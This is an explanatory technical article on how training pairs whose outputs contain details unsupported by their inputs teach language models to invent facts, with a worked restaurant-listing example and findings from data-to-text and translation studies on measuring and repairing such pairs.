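# How misaligned input-output pairs in synthetic training data teach language models to produce ungrounded details

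## What a misaligned pair is and why a model learns to invent from it

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on chosen examples, usually to fit it to a particular task or style. Each example is a training pair, made up of an input and the output the model should learn to give. Suppose a firm wants a model that turns database records into restaurant listings. One of its pairs has the record "name: Marlow's; type: restaurant; food: Italian; area: riverside" as input and the sentence "Marlow's is a cheap Italian restaurant by the river" as output. The record contains no price. Whoever wrote the sentence may have eaten there and may be right, but a model that gets only the record cannot know. If enough pairs are like this one, the model will learn to put prices into listings whose records have none, and many of those prices will be wrong.

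Misaligned pairs have long been a problem in datasets that match texts written for different purposes. They are also easy to create in synthetic data, which *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) defines as data that comes from an algorithm or generative model instead of real events or human annotation.

### Unsupported, false and missing

A detail in an output is supported, or grounded, when a reader could infer it from the input. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for annotators, who put "according to" and the source in front of a statement and ask whether an ordinary listener would agree. The statement need not appear in the source word for word. A passage that says George Harrison was born in February 1943 and released his first solo album in November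 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out. Some inferences also need outside knowledge. A reader can add up the running times of three films to get 558 minutes, but must know that the films make up *The Lord of the Rings* to accept that figure as the length of the trilogy. Annotators will disagree about some of the cases that need outside knowledge.

An unsupported detail is one that a reader could not infer from the input, whether or not it is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their test. "Cheap" in the Marlow's listing is unsupported, though it may be true. If the record wrongly listed a Greek restaurant as Italian, "Italian" in the listing would be supported even though it is false.

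*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which distort material from the input, from extrinsic ones, which add material that a reader could not infer from it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also separates intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations, but it counts a detail as extrinsic only if neither the source nor outside knowledge can verify it. A true addition can therefore be a hallucination in one survey and not in the other. In its plainest sense, "hallucination" means an unsupported or false detail that a trained model produces, but some authors, including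 Maynez and colleagues, also apply the word to text that people wrote.

A misaligned pair is a training pair whose output contains details the input doesn't support or omits something it should express. "Misaligned" here refers to the fit between input and output, not to a model's values. An omission occurs, for example, when the input record contains "family-friendly: yes" and the output listing doesn't mention it. From such pairs, a model can also learn to leave out facts. Omissions deprive the reader of information, whereas additions can mislead, and additions in the training outputs explain why a model learns to invent details.

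A pair can be defective even when everything in its output is true, because it can teach a model to add details that the input doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues defend additions to a summary as long as they are correct, but most of the additions they measured in models' summaries were not. They studied models trained on BBC articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote the article. The journalists often added true information that the article did not contain. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites a count in which 76.9% of the reference summaries in this dataset had unfaithful content. The models learned to add information too, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge, and over 90% of their extrinsic additions were erroneous.

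### The averaging behind the habit

A model learns to invent details because of what training rewards. Call the input x and the output y. The writer of y saw x and also something else, z, such as the meal, the rest of the story, or the patient. The dataset includes x and y but not z.

Training adjusts the model's probabilities, written p(y|x), so as to make the average of −log p(y|x) over all the pairs as small as possible. This quantity, the log loss, is small when the model gave a high probability to the output that the writer in fact produced, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Now let q(y|x,z) be the probability that a writer who knows both x and z produces y. Anyone who sees only x, and watches many writers at work, sees a blend of them, weighted by how common each z is:

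q̄(y|x) = Σ P(z|x) · q(y|x,z), summed over all values of z.

For a given x, the average loss splits into two terms:

average of −log p(y|x) = H(q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p).

H(q̄) is the entropy of the blend, a measure of how unpredictable the outputs are to someone who knows only x. It does not depend on the model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the blend. It is never negative and is zero only when p equals q̄, so the best model that training can find is the blend.

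*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a version of this for a teacher model that sees a written solution and a student model that does not. It also shows that the part of the loss the student can never remove equals I(Y;Z|X), the conditional mutual information between the output and the hidden material, which measures how much z reveals about y once x is known. In the restaurant case, this quantity is part of H(q̄), along with harmless unpredictability from the writer's free choice between "by the river" and "on the riverside". Log loss does not distinguish between these two sources, but a model should learn variation in phrasing and not invented facts, as *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) stresses.

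From the blend of writers, a model learns how often to include a detail and which values are typical. Where a price might appear, the model's probability of writing one matches the share of writers who gave a price for similar inputs, and the price it writes follows the spread of prices they gave. Kang and Hashimoto found an example in Gigaword, a collection of news texts with their headlines. One passage reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and its headline says the upgrade becomes available "Thursday", a day the passage does not mention. Nothing in the passage distinguishes this story from others, so a model that learns to give "Thursday" a high probability here must also invent days for other stories. Of 300 Gigaword titles that Kang and Hashimoto sorted by hand, 35% similarly required facts that were not in the passage. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in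 Large Language Models* (2026) describes what a model learns from such summaries as a degree of "abstraction and invention".

Real models never minimise their loss perfectly, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they miss the ideal in a harmless direction. If we scale a model's probability for a whole group of outputs slightly up or down, the slope of the loss has the same size as the gap between the model's rate for the group and the rate in the data. As long as there is a gap, some rescaling lowers the loss. The paper applies this to the outputs above a certain probability, but the calculation also works for the group "all listings with a price in them". If a model is flexible enough to rescale that group's probability, training will push its rate of added prices towards the rate in the pairs.

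An experiment supports the other half of the claim, that the content comes from typical values. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a mid-sized open model, on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the data, the correct answers to questions that the model found unfamiliar were half B and half C; in another, they were spread evenly over A to D. On new questions, the less familiar the subject, the closer each model's predictions came to the distribution of answers it had been trained on for unfamiliar questions. The paper calls this an intelligent "blind guess". These models lacked knowledge rather than a line in the input, a related cause of invention that *Stick to What You Know* (2026) also examines, but they averaged over the training answers in the same way.

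The average can be a bad choice when the writers never do what would be best for the model. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, had proved the same averaging result for agents that imitate an expert with a better view of the world. In one of their examples, the agent faces a row of doors, say four. The first has a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which the agent would have to find by trial and error. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 and two hide a penalty of 2. The expert knows where the reward of 2 is and always picks that door. An imitator without that knowledge learns to choose among the three at random, for an average reward of −2/3, and never learns to open the first door because the expert never opened it. A listing without a price is like the first door. If every writer in the data mentions a price, the model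 has no example of leaving it out.

Once the model has written an invented word, it treats that word as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Shaking the foundations* with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Acting alone, the model picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the chosen box always held the prize in its training data. In text, a model that has invented the word "cheap" continues as if the writer knew the place was cheap, perhaps with a remark about students. The invented details then agree with one another, which makes them harder to spot.

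Adding more pairs of the same kind does not fix this. A model trained on ten million listings instead of a hundred learns more accurately how often writers mention prices, and reproduces the habit more exactly. A larger model also only comes closer to the blend. The irremovable part of the loss, I(Y;Z|X), depends on what the inputs leave out, not on how many there are. A model with enough capacity could memorise its training pairs and push its training loss below this floor, but that would not help it describe a restaurant missing from the training data. Hossain and colleagues point out that in their setting the hidden solution belongs to the problem, so a sufficiently capable student could in principle work it out, and to that extent the information is not really hidden. A restaurant's price, however, cannot be worked out from "Italian, riverside".

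### The price example in numbers

For example, suppose 60% of restaurants are cheap and 40% are expensive, and the records contain neither the price nor anything related to it. The writers know the prices, and a share s of them mention the price. They always do so truthfully, and they are equally likely to mention it for cheap and expensive restaurants.

After the words "Marlow's is a", a perfectly trained model assigns probability 1 − s to "Italian" (which skips the price), 0.6s to "cheap", and 0.4s to "expensive". The output depends on how the software picks words from these probabilities. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability. The likeliest-word rule, or greedy decoding, takes the most probable word at every step.

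| | s = 0.4 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Italian" / "cheap" / "expensive" | 0.60 / 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.42 / 0.28 |
| Sampling: listings with a price | 40% | 70% |
| Sampling: listings with a false price | 19.2% | 33.6% |
| Likeliest word: listings with a price | 0% | 100% |
| Likeliest word: listings with a false price | 0% | 40% |

Every price in the training data was true, but 48% of the prices the model adds under sampling are false. It writes "cheap" about an expensive place with probability 0.6 × 0.4, and "expensive" about a cheap one with probability 0.4 × 0.6. Multiplying the 48% by s gives false prices in 19.2% and 33.6% of all listings.

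A sampled value is less likely to be right when there are more possible values. If the values have shares a, b, c, …, the probability that it is right is a² + b² + c² + …. For 365 equally likely dates, that is about 0.3%. This may partly explain why Maynez and colleagues found so few correct additions, because summaries add names, places and years, which a blind guess rarely gets right.

Under the rule of always picking the most likely word, the habit appears only when s is above a threshold. At s = 0.4 it never appears, so a test that used only this rule would miss it. At s = 0.7 the model calls every restaurant cheap, though only 70% of writers had the habit. This is one way for a model to amplify a fault in its data, as Kang and Hashimoto say models sometimes do. The threshold is s = 0.625, where 0.6s overtakes 1 − s, but it depends on the wording. If the writers put the price in a separate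 clause at the end, the model first chooses between stopping and going on, and the threshold is 0.5.

Ji and colleagues cite a finding that sampling methods which increase variety are also associated with more hallucination. The left-hand column shows the same pattern, but in the right-hand column the likeliest-word rule produces more false prices than sampling does. A cautious decoding rule therefore does not generally protect against misaligned pairs.

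The figures also show why training does not lead the model to omit prices. At s = 0.4, the model in the table has an average loss of 0.94 at this word, in natural logarithms. A model that reserved only 1% of its probability for prices, split in the same 60:40 ratio, would have an average loss of 2.12. The second model would be much better for readers, but training would immediately raise the probability it gives to prices.

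### Building pairs backwards and forwards

How much ends up in z depends largely on which half of the pair comes first. Backward construction starts from an existing output and generates an input to go with it. The method is older than large language models. In back-translation, which Nadăs and colleagues describe as an early form of synthetic data for machine translation, developers translate sentences in the target language back into the source language. The output half of each pair is then real text, and any clumsiness is in the input, where it does less harm. Backward construction is attractive for other tasks too, because good finished texts are plentiful and it is cheaper to ask a model what request or record might have led to a text than to have someone write a good text from a record.

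The problem arises when the generated input contains less information than the output. Back-translation loses little because a translation is supposed to carry over everything in the sentence. But a record, a list of key points or a one-line instruction is shorter than the text it stands for, and whatever the generator leaves out of the input becomes z. The output was written first, so it still contains that material, and the pair trains the model to produce it without any basis in the input. This can happen even when both halves are accurate and well written, and a reviewer who reads only the outputs will find nothing wrong.

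A check can narrow the gap if it tests whether the input supports everything in the output. *MedSynth* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a model receives a medical note and writes a conversation between doctor and patient that could have led to it. A second model then goes over the conversation to make sure it contains all the information in the note. A system trained to write notes from conversations needs this check, since the conversation will be its input and the note its output. Checking only whether the conversation is faithful to the note would miss the fault, because a short conversation can be faithful to a long note and still leave half of it unsupported.

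Forward synthesis generates the output from the input alone. The generator has seen no meal or patient, so it has no private z to include in the output. The output can contain details unsupported by the input only if the generator invents them. This does happen, because the generator is usually a language model with its own tendency to invent, and a model trained on its outputs will learn to invent at the same rate.

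A model is most likely to invent details when the format requires information that the input lacks. *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026) presents MedNotes, a system that writes clinical notes from the coded entries in electronic health records. The notes follow a standard layout with a "Subjective" section for what the patient reports, which coded records rarely contain. MedNotes instructs its model to summarise whatever context the record supports and not to make up patient statements. It scores every draft for quality and returns no note if none passes. Because backward construction starts from an existing output, it has no equivalent step unless somebody adds one.

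Many older datasets were built in neither order. Their makers paired existing texts by a rule of thumb, such as taking the opening sentence of a news article as the summary of the rest. In the terms used above, z is then whatever the author knew and put in one text but not in the other. Ji and colleagues name this divergence between source and reference as the main cause of hallucination that comes from data. They also note that models hallucinate even after training on data with very little divergence, so well-matched pairs remove only one of several causes.

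### Measuring the gap and repairing it

A simple measure of a pair's alignment is its supported share, the fraction of the output's claims that the input supports. The Marlow's sentence makes four claims: that the place is a restaurant, is Italian, is by the river and is cheap. The record supports three, so the share is 0.75. Somebody has to decide what counts as one claim, and input facts that the output omits do not affect the share.

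A high average over a whole dataset can also hide a consistent error. In the price example with s = 0.4, 60% of the pairs have a supported share of 1 and 40% have a share of 0.75, for an average of 0.9. A model trained on this dataset still adds a price to 40% of its listings, because the unsupported claims are all prices and the model learns to treat a price as a normal part of a listing.

Finding unsupported claims requires a consistency check, which tests whether the input supports everything in the output. The check can use a fixed rule, a model or a person. There are four ways to handle a pair that fails: dropping it, editing it, masking the unsupported part, or labeling it.

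The simplest repair is to remove the whole pair. Kang and Hashimoto's loss truncation automates this without any explicit check. They first train a model on all the data, then keep a running estimate of the losses and ignore the fraction of examples with the highest ones. They had noticed that Gigaword titles requiring facts absent from the passage had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for titles that followed from the passage. Summaries from the resulting model matched human references on factual accuracy.

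Loss truncation relies on unsupported outputs having a higher loss, but *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found that they do not always have one. Truncation reduced invented entities in that study without eliminating them. Some of the reference texts, taken from Cochrane medical reviews, contained the stock phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that was not in the input. The price example suggests how such details can escape truncation, which works only while they are rare enough to have a high loss. At s = 0.4, "cheap" and "expensive" have losses of 1.43 and 1.83 at the crucial word, against 0.51 for the clean continuation, so cutting the worst 40% would remove exactly the misaligned pairs. At s = 0.7, the losses are 0.87 for "cheap", 1.20 for the clean continuation and 1.27 for "expensive". Truncation would then remove the "expensive" pairs first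 and the clean pairs next, leaving a dataset in which every restaurant is cheap.

Dropping also wastes good material, since, as Ji and colleagues point out, parts of a faulty output are usually faithful to the input.

An editor can fix a misaligned pair by cutting "cheap" from the sentence or by adding "price: cheap" to the record. Adding it to the record teaches the model to state a price when the input gives one. Ji and colleagues report both methods. In some projects, annotators cut unsupported phrases from the outputs, resolve references to missing context and smooth the grammar. Others extract facts from the output and use them to correct the structured input. Cutting phrases automatically is riskier because it easily leaves ungrammatical sentences for the model to imitate, as Filippova (2020) warns in *Controlled Hallucinations*.

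**Masking** keeps the text as it is but leaves the unsupported words out of the loss. The model still sees "cheap" before it predicts "Italian", but it isn't trained to predict "cheap". In the price example, the model would then learn what follows "Marlow's is a" only from the clean pairs, and the learned rate of added prices would fall to zero. If every pair had an added price, there would be no clean pairs to learn from, and the model would keep doing whatever it did before fine-tuning. Nadăs and colleagues describe a milder method that keeps every example in the loss but gives less weight to those that look noisy.

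**Label.** Filippova leaves the pairs unchanged and tells the model how noisy each one is. To estimate the noise, she compares two models word by word, one that sees the input and one that does not. Where the model without the input predicts the next word better, the input probably does not explain that word. From this comparison, she gives each pair a noise level, which the model receives as part of its input during training. When the model is used, an operator sets the level to its lowest value. She calls this setting a "hallucination knob". In terms of the derivation, the label reveals one piece of z, whether the writer was one of those who add things. The blend then separates into a clean part and a noisy part, and the operator asks for the clean one. If a noisy pair is wrongly labeled as clean, its invented details end up in the clean part.

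## Restaurant descriptions and Wikipedia biographies written from data records

Some of the earliest experiments that deliberately changed how well training inputs matched their outputs, and measured the effect, come from data-to-text generation, the task of turning a record or table into prose. Most date from 2019 and 2020 and used small networks, many of which had learned language only from the dataset being studied, so their error rates do not apply to current models. But unsupported details are easy to find in this task, because a reader can compare a sentence with its record field by field.

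### Correcting the restaurant records

The 2017 E2E dataset pairs short restaurant records with descriptions written by crowd workers. A record can have eight attributes: name, kind of establishment, food, price range, customer rating, area, suitability for families and a nearby landmark. The workers often omitted attributes or added some that the record lacked, and the dataset's creators estimated that about 40% of the pairs were faulty. People who write from data add details partly because they know things the data does not contain. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) lists this background knowledge among the causes of such mismatches, and reproduces a table description that mentions a "fun game" with no basis in the table.

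Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, corrected the pairs and retrained the same systems. They changed the records rather than the texts, using a script with a list of patterns to find phrases in each description that signal an attribute and then rewrite the record to match. Changing the texts to fit the records would have required a writer.

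One record describes a coffee shop called Cotto with seven attributes, including a riverside location and prices below £20. A worker placed Cotto in the city centre and did not mention the price. The script therefore changed the area in the record to "city centre" and deleted the price range. Comparing the old record with the new one also gives a measure of how faulty the pair was, the slot error rate, where a slot is an attribute with its value:

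slot error rate = (added slots + missing slots + wrong values) / all slots

The Cotto description has one missing slot and one wrong value out of seven, so its rate is 2/7, or 29%. The average over the original training set was 17.69%. Researchers can apply the same formula to a trained model's outputs. The formula covers only the eight attributes, so it would not count an invented remark about friendly staff.

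The main system in the study, TGen, is a recurrent network, a type that predates the transformers behind current language models. It generates several candidate sentences for each record. An optional reranker estimates which slots each candidate expresses and picks the candidate that fits the record best. On the original test set, training on corrected records cut the slot error rate from 15.94% to 0.97% without the reranker, and from 4.27% to 0.12% with it. Clean data without the reranker therefore led to fewer errors than noisy data with it.

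Clean data did not help every system much. SC-LSTM, a network with a built-in mechanism that controls which parts of the record it expresses, improved only from 31.51% to 29.37%. Dušek and colleagues suspect that it needed more specific names and values replaced with placeholders than this dataset allowed.

The correction made the training records more varied as well as more accurate. Descriptions that had shared one record now often had different ones, so the number of distinct training records rose from 4,862 to 8,362, and this variety might itself help a model. The authors argue that accuracy mattered more, because the gain also appears on a corrected test set whose records are just as varied (4.05% to 0.87% with the reranker). This argument is weak, since a model trained on varied records should also do better on varied tests. The authors planned further experiments to separate the two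 effects.

### Why these models mostly left facts out

If unsupported details in the training texts teach a model to invent details, removing them should be the part of the cleaning that helps. Dušek and colleagues tested this by correcting one kind of fault at a time. The table gives their results for TGen with the reranker, as percentages of slots.

| Faults corrected in training | Original test: all errors | Original test: missing | Original test: added | Corrected test: missing | Corrected test: added |
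|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.27 | 4.11 | 0.14 | 3.59 | 0.40 |
| Added facts only | 3.09 | 3.04 | 0.04 | 3.23 | 0.05 |
| Missing facts only | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 1.40 | 0.37 |
| All | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.07 |

Correcting the missing facts in the training data removed most of the models' errors, while correcting the added facts barely helped. Almost all of the errors were omissions. Annotators also checked 100 outputs from the model trained on the original data and found 22 missing facts and no added ones. Correcting only the added facts left 23 omissions in the sample, and correcting only the missing facts left one.

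The paper tentatively offers three reasons. Correcting the omissions may have given the network harder training examples, because the corrected records match everything in the text. The network may also have memorised which words tend to go together. Other researchers blame such memorisation for invented details, and it could equally lead a model to skip a slot. Finally, the test records are longer than the training records, averaging 6.91 slots against 5.52, and many have all eight.

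The third reason may explain much of the puzzle. A model cannot add a slot to a record that already has all eight, so the original test set was poorly suited to measuring added facts. On the corrected test set, whose records vary more, correcting only the added facts in the training data cut additions from 0.40% to 0.05%, while correcting only the missing facts cut them to just 0.37%. The second result does not support, on this test set, Dušek and colleagues' conclusion that correcting omissions reduces both kinds of error. Added facts in the training pairs seem to have caused mainly additions in the outputs, and missing facts mainly omissions, as expected from the averaging argument.

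The script was also better at fixing omissions than additions. Toyama, Sudoh and Nakamura (2022), in *E2E Refined Dataset*, checked the records by hand and counted 10,931 omissions and 10,028 additions in the original training set, compared with 23 omissions and 4,475 additions in the cleaned version. When the script fails to recognise a phrase, it deletes the attribute from the record, which creates a new addition because the text still mentions it. One of the Cotto descriptions gives "a price range of £20", but the script deleted the price from its record. The models trained with "added facts only" corrected therefore probably still saw thousands of added facts.

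Additions may have been so rare in the outputs because they were uncommon in the training texts. Toyama and colleagues' count implies that workers filled roughly 10% of the empty slots in the training records. A system that searches for the most probable sentence, as TGen does, would usually leave such a slot empty, just as the likeliest-word rule hides the price habit when only 40% of writers have it. This reasoning doesn't explain the omissions. Workers dropped only about 5% of the filled slots, yet TGen without its reranker dropped almost 16% of them on the original test set. Something besides the writers' average habits must have contributed, perhaps the length of the test records.

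### Infoboxes, first sentences and a misleading score

WikiBio, a dataset from 2016, contains automatically matched pairs of a Wikipedia biography's infobox and the article's first sentence. Nobody wrote the sentences from the infoboxes, so the two match much less closely than the pairs in the restaurant data. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) had three crowd workers judge each pair in a sample. By majority vote, 62% of the sentences contained information that a reader could not infer from the infobox. The workers' agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement) because they disagreed about what one can reasonably infer from a table.

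Such sentences are a problem for evaluation as well as training. Researchers usually scored a model by comparing its output with the human-written sentence, called the reference. BLEU, the most common score, uses only the output and the reference, not the table. It counts how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short.

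Dhingra and colleagues show the consequence with the infobox of Michael Dahlquist, a drummer from Seattle. The reference also includes a detail missing from the infobox, that he played in "the Seattle band Silkworm". Dhingra and colleagues compared three invented outputs that were identical up to the word "drummer". ROUGE is another score based on overlap with the reference, and PARENT is the score the paper proposes.

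| How the output ends | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| stops at "drummer" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

The first output is false but gets the highest BLEU score. Its structure is similar to the reference's, so it matches "in the" and "band" and avoids the penalty for short outputs. A model that learned to add a band's name after the word "drummer" would score higher than one that used only facts from the infobox.

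PARENT compares the output with both the reference and the table. For every word sequence g, it first estimates w(g), the probability that the table supports g. In the simplest version, w(g) is the share of the words in g that occur in the table, so "Washington" gets 1 and "Grateful Dead" gets 0. Leaving aside a correction for repeated sequences, the calculation has these parts:

- Precision is the average credit of the sequences in the output. A sequence earns 1 if it occurs in the reference, and w(g) if it does not.
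- Recall against the reference is the share of the reference's sequences that the output contains, with each sequence weighted by w(g). "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so a model loses nothing by leaving it out.
- Recall against the table is the average share of each table entry's words that the output reproduces in the right order.

The two recalls combine as (reference recall)^(1−λ) × (table recall)^λ, where λ sets the importance of the table. Unless λ has been tuned on human judgements, PARENT makes it larger when the reference covers little of the table. PARENT then balances precision and recall in one score for each output and averages these scores over the test set.

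Dhingra and colleagues collected 8,800 human comparisons between outputs to see which scores were reliable. They told the workers to penalize a sentence for information absent from the table, even if it was true. Across two sets of models, PARENT's average correlation with the human rankings was 0.84, against 0.48 for BLEU and −0.03 for ROUGE. Among thirteen settings of a single model, ROUGE's correlation was −0.59, so a developer who tuned that model by ROUGE would probably have chosen a worse setting. The workers also preferred the best model's sentences to the references, so in a dataset like this, making a model's output more like the references could make it less useful to readers.

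PARENT is reliable mainly for comparing whole systems. On single pairs of sentences, it agreed with the human choice only about 60% of the time, against 56% for BLEU. It also gives full credit to any sequence of words that appears in the reference, even if the data record doesn't support it. The paper defends this by arguing that a model is very unlikely to produce an extra detail like "Silkworm" by itself. That is true for rare names, but a trained model fills in typical values, which often match the reference. If the infobox has no nationality and the reference has "American", a model that writes "American" by default gets full credit for it.

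### Keeping the noisy pairs

In WikiBio, 62% of the sentences contain details missing from the infobox, so a strict filter would remove most of the pairs. Filippova tested such a filter by training a network only on the fifth of the data with the greatest overlap between infobox and sentence. The network's outputs were slightly more precise than those of one trained on all the data, but they included less of the infobox's information, and BLEU fell from 41.0 to 31.9.

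Her alternative is to keep all the pairs and give each a noise label, which an operator sets to its lowest level when using the model. She scored the Wikipedia sentence in each pair for "hallucination" and divided the scores into five levels, each with its own tag in front of the input. One version of the score is the share of the sentence's distinct words that do not occur in the infobox. The other version uses the two models described earlier and is the share of words that the model with the input predicts wrongly and gives a lower probability than the model without the input does.

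These scores can disagree. One sentence describes Ozren Nedoklan as a Yugoslav footballer and manager, although his infobox lists no occupation and does not contain the word "Yugoslav". Word overlap gives the sentence a high noise score, but the comparison of models gives it zero because the infobox lists football clubs and years as a manager, which imply his occupation.

Human raters then judged outputs for 200 infoboxes. They rated 51% of the ordinary network's sentences fully faithful, against 76% with the overlap label and 66% with the label from the two models. Including mostly faithful sentences raises the figures to 67%, 82% and 80%. The sentences covered an average of 4.5 table cells without a label, 4.3 with the overlap label and 4.5 with the other. BLEU fell from 41.0 to about 36 with either label, so a team that evaluated the models only by BLEU would have rejected both labels.

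A single label for a whole pair is crude when the data supports most of the sentence. The infobox of the cyclist Kian Emadi supports his name and his sport, but not the birth date or the word "British" in his first sentence. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, therefore labeled individual words. Their procedure gives each noun, adjective and number a score of 1 if it occurs in the infobox. Otherwise the score depends on how often the word appears alongside the same infobox entry elsewhere in the dataset. It then averages the scores within each short statement, so that all of "born 29 July 1992" gets the same score, and treats statements below a threshold as unsupported. Compared with human labels, it labeled 87.5% of words correctly but found only about 60% of the unsupported ones. It can miss an unsupported word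 that often appears with an infobox entry, because it counts that as support.

The model that uses these labels has three parallel decoders (the parts of a network that produce text): one for content, one for hallucination and one for fluency. When the data record supports the next word in a training sentence, the content and fluency decoders have equal weight and the hallucination decoder is off. When the record doesn't support the word, the hallucination decoder replaces the content decoder. The fluency decoder thus still learns sentence structure from unsupported words, but the content decoder doesn't train on them. When the model generates text, an operator sets the three weights by hand. Rebuffel and colleagues chose 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency, because turning the hallucination decoder off completely made the outputs a little more precise but less complete.

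By the researchers' own automatic labels, 4.20% of the words from a standard network were unsupported, compared with 1.43% from the model with three decoders and 23.82% in the original Wikipedia sentences. Even the standard network therefore added much less than its training texts did. Because these labels also guided the training, the human ratings are better evidence. The ratings also cover a simpler remedy, a standard network trained on sentences from which the researchers had deleted every word labeled "unsupported".

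| Source of the sentences | Factual | Fluent or mostly fluent | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.0% | 98.7% | 4.47 |
| Competing model with the highest BLEU | 55.0% | 97.4% | 4.45 |
| Network trained on sentences with deletions | 86.1% | 93.5% | 4.07 |
| Model with three decoders | 76.6% | 99.6% | 4.46 |

The sentences produced by deletion were the most factual, but they were short and sometimes broken. For the historian Wayne R. Dynes, the network wrote only that he "is a professor", although the infobox also gave his birth date and two more occupations. Someone who needs a safe one-line entry might still prefer deletion, while the three decoders suit a reader who wants most of the infobox in good prose and can accept an error in about a quarter of the sentences.

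Masking, which leaves unsupported words in the text but excludes them from the loss, needs no special decoder. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) tried it in Chinese-to-English machine translation in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*. They had only 870 translated sentences from patents, the field they wanted to cover, and millions from law, news and subtitles. A teacher model trained on this mixture translated 2.9 million more patent sentences, and a student model was trained on the results. These pairs came from forward synthesis, but the teacher had little training data from patents and added words that the source sentences didn't support, which the student then learned to imitate.

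Zhou and colleagues trained a detector to find invented words without human labels. To make its training examples, they blanked out parts of correct translations, had a language model that could not see the Chinese fill the gaps, and marked every word that had changed. The detector then flagged words in the teacher's translations, and the student's training skipped the loss on those words. BLEU is more useful here, because a reference translation should contain what the source does, and it rose from 19.31 to 20.32. The share of invented words in the student's output fell from 10.00% to 6.37%, although the same detector measured this. Kang and Hashimoto's method of dropping whole high-loss examples reached a BLEU of 19.91 and a share of 8.26%. Deleting the flagged words before training worked less well than skipping their loss. The paper suggests this was probably because deletion left too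 many ungrammatical sentences.

Masking helped more when the data was very noisy. In a separate test, the researchers trained on successively larger and noisier selections of Sinhala and English sentences from the web. At 10 million English words, BLEU fell to 0.14 with ordinary training but stayed at 5.18 with masking, which is still poor. For Nepali, both methods got worse once the selection passed 2 million words. Many of those pairs may not have been translations of each other at all, so masking would have left little to learn from.

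### Invention after faithful references

All these methods work around unsupported text. Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove it when they built *ToTTo*, a dataset of more than 120,000 one-sentence descriptions of material from Wikipedia tables. Annotators highlighted the table cells that supported an existing Wikipedia sentence, deleted the phrases without support and repaired what remained. One sentence began with the sprinter Gabriele Becker's German under-23 title, which was not in the table. The edited version states only that she competed at the 1995 World Championships, individually and in the relay.

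Models trained on these sentences still invented details. Human judges found 76.2% of the best model's outputs faithful, against 93.6% of the references. For a rugby match that Western Province lost 17–6 in 1939, the model wrote that this was the first Currie Cup and that Western Province had won. Parikh and colleagues take the gap as strong evidence that faithful references are not enough to make a model's outputs faithful. Earlier datasets could not have shown this, because nobody could tell whether errors came from the model itself or from noisy training sentences.

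The evidence is a little less clear than it looks, because annotators could consult the whole table, while the models did best with only the highlighted cells, their row and column headings, and the titles of the page and section. Some sentences depend on the rest of the table. One describes a season as the American football player Travis Kelce's last in college and his figures as career highs, and both claims require comparison with his other seasons. In a sample of 100 sentences, 13% needed a comparison across rows, columns or cells, and 12% needed background information. A sentence that depends on the rest of the table can be faithful to the table but partly unsupported by the model's input, so it trains the model to make comparisons it cannot check. But supplying the entire table lowered BLEU from 43.9 to 26.8, apparently because these models could not pick out the relevant parts of a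 large table.

In another comparison from the same paper, Parikh and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of a missing input by training the model on the same sentences with and without the titles. In their sample, 82% of the sentences needed the page title, often because it contains the name of the person the sentence is about. With the titles, the model correctly wrote that Pillarella played Tommy in the film *Pizza Bagel*, but without them it gave the part to someone called Harris. Removing the titles left the training sentences as faithful to the full source as before, but many now contained a name missing from the model's input, and the model supplied one of its own. Its PARENT score fell from 52.6 to 42.6 without the titles.

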